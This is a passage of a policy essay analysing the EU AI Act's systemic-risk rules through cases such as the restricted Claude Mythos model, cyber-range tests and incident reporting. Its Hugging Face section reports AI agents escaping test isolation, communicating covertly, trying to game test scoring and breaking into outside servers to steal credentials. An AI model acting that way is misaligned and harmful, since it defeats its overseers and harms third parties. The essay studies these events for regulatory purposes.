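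Only the risk that the model adds should count against it. If the attacker's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 without the model and 1 in 250 with it, the model adds 3 in 1,000, or €60 million of expected harm. This fits the "increased by" reading of Article 3(65).

Risks with the same average loss can also cause very different harms. Most people can absorb a loss of €5, but a sudden loss of €20 billion could bankrupt companies and close hospitals. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but does not require multiplying them, so a regulator could reasonably give severe harm extra weight.

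### Why Anthropic limited access to Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest real example of a very capable model with few users. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company claimed that the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

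Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* names eleven of them: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, but said it eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of this class safely.

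That makes a little over 50 outside organisations, although a company like Microsoft could give the model to many employees. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union, about 200 times the number of organisations with access to Mythos. But the software Mythos could examine runs on billions of devices.

### Three attempts in ten, then six

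The AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, evaluated these abilities as an outsider. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos had little advantage on easier puzzles. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out that it solved more than 85 per cent of those at "apprentice" level, much like several other leading models.

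The larger difference appeared in a simulated attack on a company network. The simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete every step and take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never took over the whole network.

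In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, two equally good versions could differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the two results are better evidence of progress than the first alone.

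One user can try repeatedly, so even a 30 per cent success rate per attempt can give a high overall chance of success. If attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. At 60 per cent per attempt, it is about 99 per cent. These figures may be too high, because a real company might block the attacker after the first failure.

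### Mythos under Article 3(65)

The Act sets no minimum number of users for the systemic-risk class. A model qualifies if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and Mythos was one of the most advanced when Anthropic announced it, so the Commission would not need to designate it for its impact. The narrow reading, which excludes popular models of ordinary ability, therefore still covers Mythos.

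Whether the risk of a major cyberattack is systemic depends on the definition's other conditions. The impact on the Union market has to come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to interests such as public security. The model's reach is too small here, because so few organisations have access. The definition refers to the reach of the model itself, which doesn't include everyone whose software it might attack. If it did, a simple hacking program could have a reach of billions.

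The alternative based on harm fits a model with few users much better. An attack on hospitals or a power company would damage health and public security. A provider can foresee such an attack even if every approved customer is honest, because an employee might misuse the model or a thief might steal a password. The Code of Practice also treats the potential for a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm as a sign of systemic risk. Limiting access makes an attack less likely but does little to reduce the damage if it happens.

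The hardest condition is that the impact "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". If someone used Mythos to find a flaw in a browser and attacked 10,000 companies, the harm would spread through the browser, and the victims might have no connection with Anthropic or its customers. On a strict reading, that harm would not have propagated across the model's value chain.

The same problem arises when someone uses a chatbot to prepare a chemical attack, and it can be answered the same way: the dangerous ability itself spreads to everyone who gets access. For Mythos, the word "can" would also have to cover access that Anthropic may give later. This reading of the definition is reasonable, though it stretches the wording more for Mythos than for a model that thousands of firms already build on.

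Limited access still matters once a model is classified as posing systemic risk. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* treats vetted users and staged access as the kind of measures that guidance on systemic risk recommends. A provider can use these measures to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it must still assess the risk.

### Few users also means few witnesses

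When thousands of companies use a model, some of them will notice faults and complain. A model with 50 selected customers has far fewer people checking it, and those customers may have agreed not to talk about it. The authorities therefore depend more on the provider's cooperation.

Britain got that cooperation quickly. Its AI Security Institute cannot enforce regulation, but it published its results within six days of the announcement, according to Farrell (2026) in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. The EU had a law but, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, waited months to test the model, after American export-control orders.

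In May, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic had to give assurances and reduce potential risks. The Commission and Anthropic had already met four or five times, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). Regnier said the issue was not whether Europeans had access to Mythos, because the EU had laws to deal with such risks.

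His argument has a gap. Article 2(1)(a) of the Act, as reproduced in the legal database AGORA, covers providers that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union. It sets no minimum number of customers, so one European customer might be enough for the Act to apply. But most of the organisations with access were American, and it is unclear whether any of them used the model in Europe.

### When only the developer uses the model

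Suppose an AI company gives outsiders no access to a model, but 300 of its engineers use it to write software for the model's successor. Even though the model has no customers, a thief could steal it, or it could act outside its instructions and damage other companies' computers.

Under Recital 97, as the European Commission summarises it, a model that a provider builds into its own AI system normally counts as placed on the market once that system is on the market or in service. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. Systemic-risk models are excluded from this exception. The table shows how this applies to three internal uses.

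| Internal use in the Union | Ordinary model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying up the company's old program code | Exempt | Counts as placed on the market |
| Processing claims for an insurer's customers | Counts as placed on the market | Counts as placed on the market |
| Sorting applications for the company's own jobs | Counts as placed on the market | Counts as placed on the market |

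A recital cannot extend the scope of an article, and Article 2(1)(a) covers placing a model on the market or putting a *system* into service, but does not mention putting a *model* into service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) examines arguments on both sides and calls it an open question whether the Act covers models used only internally. It leans towards including them, because leading developers usually build a model into a system before their staff work with it, and recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market.

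Apollo Research also suggests that a developer might be linked to the EU by using its system there, having staff there who use it, or sending them the system's output. An American developer with 30 engineers in Dublin could fall under the Act in this way. But those engineers' work mainly makes the company a deployer of an AI system, while Article 55 applies to providers of models. To treat the company as a provider, a regulator would still need to rely on recital 97. If the developer has no staff in the EU and sends no output there, the case for covering it is even weaker.

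Two exemptions further complicate the question. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research considers this exemption narrow, and a model that helps to build the next commercial product would probably not qualify. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.

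The second exemption became a practical problem after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the resulting dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

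The Commission took a broader view when it told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers' duties on systemic risk run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks linked to the development of their models (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). The duty to notify the Commission before a model exists also suggests that lawmakers meant to cover at least some of what happens before release.

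Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* mentions another way the rules might apply, since the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. That phrase fits a planned trial, such as a delivery robot on a public street, better than a model that leaves a closed test by accident.

The official's argument also has a weakness, because a company can affect a market without placing anything on it. A fire at a chemical plant can raise prices across Europe even if the plant sells nothing there. The Commission has a better case when a company later releases the model, since by then the company should have assessed the risks from developing it. If the company never releases the model, Scannell's reading seems closer to the wording of Article 2(8), at least for pure testing.

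That would mean a company that considered a model too dangerous to sell could have fewer duties than one that sold it, even while running the model on its own computers. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by explicitly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU could add a similar sentence to Article 2 so that the Court of Justice would not have to infer the rule from a recital.

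### What sceptics make of the tests

The claim that a few users can cause enormous harm still depends on whether test results carry over to the real world. In the British simulations, nobody was defending the network, common security tools were absent, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

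The tests did not include hardened networks, so they do not support the claim in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* that Mythos cannot reliably attack them. The institute also found that results were still improving at the largest amount of computing it allowed, so the model might have done better with more. For the EU's purposes, success against weak systems may be enough to cause concern, since a local hospital or water company can have old software and no security team.

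The evidence on biological weapons offers sceptics more support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could use mid-2025 AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. All attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

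The main measure was how many people completed the core series of tasks. Four people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The result is useful because earlier worries relied heavily on written tests, and a model that answers questions about an experiment may not help a beginner carry it out.

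But the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. With groups of this size and so few successes, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if AI more than tripled the success rate. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a small disadvantage) to 2.6 times (a large benefit).

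The trial also cannot show what models released in 2026 can do. A newer model might explain a failed step better or recognise a mistake in a photograph, but only another trial could show whether that helps. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who may need help with only one difficult step. It shows that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but systemic risk could come from a much rarer event, such as one skilled person succeeding where they would otherwise have failed.

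### Lower risk or later risk

Restricting a model lowers the risk while the restriction lasts, if nobody steals the model or misuses their access. That period was short for Mythos-level abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, that Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is in the same class but has safeguards against hacking infrastructure and questions about sensitive biology.

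Safeguards can replace a short customer list, but they have to work much more often. If a million people use the public model and one in 100,000 both wants to cause serious harm and gets past the safeguards, the model has ten dangerous users, while the restricted version may have had none. Anthropic can still watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, as it could with Mythos.

Restricting access to a model also does not keep its abilities rare if another company develops them within weeks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the cyber abilities of leading models were doubling every 4.7 months. By May, both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had clearly exceeded that pace, though it was uncertain whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

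Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter most because nobody can withdraw them or monitor every copy. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published two months later, put the gap at four to eight months. By these estimates, counting from April 2026, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between July and December of that year.

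Neither estimate is specific to hacking, and both are about a year old. An open model can match a leading one on general questions and still fail at long attacks, or the reverse. The gap may also be longer for a model that few people can use, because rival developers cannot easily train their own models on its answers.

A delay of a few months can still do lasting good if defenders use it well. Suppose Mythos finds 5,000 serious flaws and software companies repair 700 a month. If an open-weight equivalent appears after three months, 2,900 flaws remain for attackers to find. If it appears after eight months, the companies have repaired them all, and the delay has permanently lowered the risk from those flaws. In practice, many organisations install updates late, and new software brings new flaws.

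The time gained by restricting access to a model is less useful against a biological weapon than against a software attack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but developing a vaccine and producing enough of it usually takes much longer. Restricted access may do little more than delay the danger unless governments use the time to improve disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment or check who orders genetic material.

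The Act's standard rises as the most advanced models improve, which could make it harder to regulate open-weight models that later reach the level of Mythos Preview. By then, the best restricted models will probably be well ahead. If an open-weight model's training compute also stayed below the threshold, the Act would not presume that it had high-impact capabilities, and a comparison with the newest models might not show them either. The Act could then classify a model as posing systemic risk when 50 vetted organisations have access to it, but not an equally capable model that anyone can download.

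## When does a failure in one place show a systemic risk?

A clinic in Ghent uses an AI tool to copy laboratory results into patients' files. One result is "1,250", which in Belgium means one and a quarter. The model behind the tool reads it as one thousand two hundred and fifty, and a doctor who trusts the file prescribes a dangerous dose. Only one patient is harmed, but the model may misread the same figure in every other product that runs on it.

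Now suppose a port closes for four days because its operator let a scheduling program control the cranes and switched off human approval of each change. Lorries queue for kilometres and factories run short of parts. This is a far larger event, but it is little evidence of danger elsewhere if no other port uses those settings.

An event has already happened at a certain place and time, whereas a risk concerns harm that could still happen. Article 3(2) of the AI Act therefore defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. One event can disrupt a whole city, as in the chain reaction described in recital 110, but even a small one can be the first sign of a systemic risk.

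### Tracing the fault

To judge whether a failure shows a systemic risk, investigators need to know if the fault lies in the model or in how someone deployed it, if it can recur elsewhere, and what stopped the harm from spreading.

They can often locate the fault by changing one thing at a time. In Ghent, they could give the same laboratory result to the same model in a different product, and then put a different model into the clinic's tool.

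| | Another model in the clinic's tool reads the figure correctly | Another model in the clinic's tool misreads it too |
|---|---|---|
| The same model misreads it in another product | Fault in the model | Fault that several models share, or separate faults in both products |
| The same model reads it correctly in another product | Fault in how the model and the tool work together | Probably a fault in the clinic's tool |

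Sometimes a failure comes from the way programs interact. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients, but the unchanged alarm program was designed around the old scores and may now perform worse. An inspector who tested each program separately might find nothing wrong with the update. Other hospitals would be at risk only if they combined the same two programs.

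A lack of reports from other users is also evidence of whether a fault can recur. Suppose 500 clinics use the model, and a fault in it would give each clinic a 1 per cent chance of a wrong dose in any month. On average, five clinics would have a wrong dose each month, and the chance of one or none having one would be only about 4 per cent. If only one clinic reports a wrong dose that month, the cause is therefore more likely to be local.

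But this reasoning works only if the clinics notice their mistakes. If they notice and report just one in ten, the chance of receiving no more than one report rises to 91 per cent, so a single report gives almost no information about the other 499 clinics.

It matters what stopped the harm, because some protections exist everywhere and others depend on luck. If a pharmacist caught the wrong dose in a check that every clinic carries out, the next wrong dose will probably be caught as well. But if a nurse caught it only by happening to remember the patient's last result, the next clinic may miss a similar error.

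### One death is enough for a report

The law collects evidence of local failures. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
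- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition sets no minimum number of victims, and the harm does not have to spread. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report such incidents to the AI Office. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives signatories these deadlines for an initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
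|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. The company must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, although the Act's definition does not name them.

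The initial report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. It does not have to include a root cause analysis, which explains what the model produced, why it did so and which safeguards failed. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, adding this analysis when it is available. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The AI Office may therefore learn of a death within ten days but not find out for months whether the same fault could cause another.

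The final report must also describe any related patterns the company has found, such as data on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company must reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its models' systemic risks are unacceptable, even if they involved another company's similar model. One local failure can therefore require several companies to re-examine their own models.

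If the model in Ghent is an ordinary one, these duties do not cover it, and the AI Office may never hear about the wrong dose.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented test of these distinctions is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a task independently. They were supposed to have no contact with one another or the open internet.

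About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

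According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, saw some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, but did not compromise Modal's own platform. An update to OpenAI (2026), the company's first public account, adds that the agents used four accounts on four other services.

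Hugging Face detected the attack and cut the agents off on 13 July, and announced the breach three days later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and connected it to the attack on Hugging Face the next day. It then shut down the internal model that had led the attack and paused some training of models meant for release. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data.

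### A fault in the model or in the test?

The main evidence for a fault in the deployment is a comparison that OpenAI made afterwards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. In July, OpenAI had used neither these protections nor the monitoring that it estimates would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

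A hundredfold reduction is large, but it does not remove the fault. If 2 per cent of runs without the protections attacked outside systems, one in 5,000 runs with them would still do so. A company that ran a million such tasks with the protections could expect 200 attacks. The comparison comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

Other evidence points to the models themselves. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the limits of their environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The model had therefore acquired these behaviours before the July test and would have shown them in any other setting. More than one model was involved. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a third model broke into OpenAI's network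 on 19 July using material that earlier agents had left behind.

The fault therefore lay in both the models and the test. The models had learned to get round obstacles by forbidden means, and the test gave them the opportunity and a reason to do so. Most of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board (93 per cent) were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Similar behaviour could therefore recur in ordinary work, which also includes impossible tasks. A company might ask an agent to retrieve a file that no longer exists, or to finish a report that needs figures nobody collected. Most such tasks do not require hacking skills, and OpenAI's public products have more safeguards. But Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

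Hugging Face's defences did much to stop the harm. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop it. In late May, its staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to one of the tests, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop it. Many agents' runs also ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. A victim without a capable security team might have taken much longer to notice, and the damage could have been greater.

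### Security failure or warning?

Some accounts treat the attack mainly as a failure at one company. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both stress weak monitoring and missed warning signs. On this view, better isolation and a quicker response would have prevented the attack, and the main lesson is how to run a dangerous test.

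Others see the attack as a warning about AI in general. OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes it as a real example of the kind of systemic risk the Act was meant to address.

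The word "systemic" can confuse the comparison. The news site CyberScoop, in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, reports that OpenAI blamed a "systemic failure of alignment and security", where alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. "Systemic" here seems to mean that several things went wrong within OpenAI, which is not its meaning in Article 3(65).

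The attack was fairly contained. Most of the known damage was to two companies, and it would be hard to show a significant impact on the Union market. The attack matters much more as evidence of risk, because loss of control and cyber offence are two of the Code's four specified risks. The security reading explains why the agents got out in July, but not why so many of them attacked another company once they could. The systemic reading is therefore more convincing, although one incident cannot show how likely a worse attack is.

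The independent investigation leaves much of this unresolved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say their work did not cover, among other things, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answers to these questions would best show how far the risk extends beyond OpenAI.

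The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations, in which outsiders check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. Under the Code, the developer carries out the root cause analysis itself.

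It is also uncertain when the Code's reporting period began. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, which would make a report on a serious breach due by 25 July. But on 5 July, its responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network, and they revoked the agents' credentials that day. The Code does not require the victim to be another company, so if this was a serious breach and the responders understood the models' role, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Lawyers could dispute both conditions, as well as whether the Act covered the tests at all.

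### One water company and an ordinary model

The Hugging Face case involved some of the most advanced models. A failure in one place can also be serious when a vital service relies on an ordinary model. Suppose a water company that serves 600,000 people monitors the pressure in its pipes with a program built on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 7 per cent of the threshold for the presumption, and few other firms use it.

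Carey uses critical infrastructure to illustrate how a model below the threshold could still pose a systemic risk, while one above it might pose none. His criticism of the split between models and systems also applies here, because systemic risk can materialise in a system whose maker has few duties. If the system is not high-risk, they are mostly transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content.

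He also thinks firms could avoid regulation by putting a powerful model into a product that the Act treats as harmless. A general office assistant, for example, might run on one of the most advanced models and have access to a company's email, payments and customer records. The model's provider must assess systemic risks, but the firm that gave the assistant this access does not.

Carey goes further and claims that any system containing a systemic-risk model carries that systemic risk. This seems too strong. A model has little chance to harm anyone through a recipe website that sends it a list of ingredients and displays only the text it returns, but it could do much more harm as an agent with administrator rights.

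The Code partly closes the gap. Signatories recognise that their assessments should include the software into which others may integrate the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. This helps with common uses like office assistants, but not with the water company's case, because the provider of an ordinary model does not have to carry out such an assessment.

The main reply to Carey is that the high-risk rules already cover critical infrastructure. He accepts that these rules apply to systems in high-risk sectors whichever model they use. Annex III of the Act covers safety components used to manage and operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It separately lists systems that sort emergency calls or dispatch ambulances. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and security, and design it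 so that people can oversee it.

For a single critical service, these duties are often more useful than a systemic-risk assessment by the model's provider. The maker of the pressure monitor knows which alarms the monitor controls and whether an engineer can close a valve by hand, while a model provider in another country probably does not. The provider's assessment matters more if the fault is in the model and other critical services use that model.

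But the high-risk rules also have a gap. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A program that decides when the pumps run may be essential to the supply, so a literal reading would exclude it, even though its failure could leave 600,000 people without water. Regulators could avoid this result by considering whether a failure would endanger people.

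The rules for Annex III systems also do not apply until 2 December 2027, because the 2026 Omnibus delayed them. They include a duty to report serious incidents to national authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days, deadlines similar to the Code's. Until the rules apply, a failure of the pressure monitor would not trigger that duty, and the ordinary model's provider has no equivalent duty. Other laws may still require the water company to report a serious disruption, but the report need not explain the model's part in it.

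### Who is responsible for a changed model?

The model that fails has often been modified since its provider released it. A software firm might train the 8-billion-parameter model further on the water company's maintenance records so that it learns the names of the pumps and valves. If the model then fails to respond to a dangerous drop in pressure, the provider and the software firm may each blame the other.

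The one-third rule in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines would make the software firm a model provider itself only if its further training used more than 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train the original model. Training on 2 billion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula, so the firm would have to use more than 2,500 times as much compute to pass that threshold.

If the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines use the relevant legal threshold instead. The cutoff is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a firm modifying a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for one modifying an ordinary model. A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes.

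Article 25 sets a separate test for systems, which does not depend on compute. A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk, or if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company turns a general chat assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes responsible for a high-risk system even though it has not retrained the model.

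| What the software firm does | Provider of a model? | Provider of a high-risk system once the rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a water-pressure monitor on an unchanged model | No | Yes |
| Retrains the model slightly for the monitor | No | Yes |
| Retrains it with more than a third of the original compute for the monitor | Yes, for its changes | Yes |
| Retrains it with more than a third of the original compute to write adverts | Yes, for its changes | No |

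The threshold of a third of the original model's training compute gives small firms a clear rule and spares most of them a provider's obligations. But a firm could make a small, dangerous change to a systemic-risk model and sell the result to hundreds of customers, creating a large-scale risk that it doesn't have to assess under Article 55. The original provider might have to consider such changes if they were foreseeable, but it cannot test a version it has never seen.

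Article 25 is easier to apply when somebody has clearly chosen a new purpose. Schnurr, whose research centre has Apple and Microsoft as members, doubts that the article suits AI agents. An engineer might give an AI assistant access to the company's network to write weekly reports, and the assistant might start adjusting alarm settings because that makes the reports tidier. Nobody would have decided to use the assistant for a high-risk purpose, so it is unclear who would be responsible for it as a high-risk system.

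After a failure, the software firm can run the same readings through the original model and its own version. If both miss the drop in pressure, other firms that use the original may be in danger, and its provider needs to know. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter must make it easier for such firms to report serious incidents and tell them about any direct reporting channel. The provider of this ordinary model has no such duty, so it may learn of the problem only if someone at the software firm decides to write to it.
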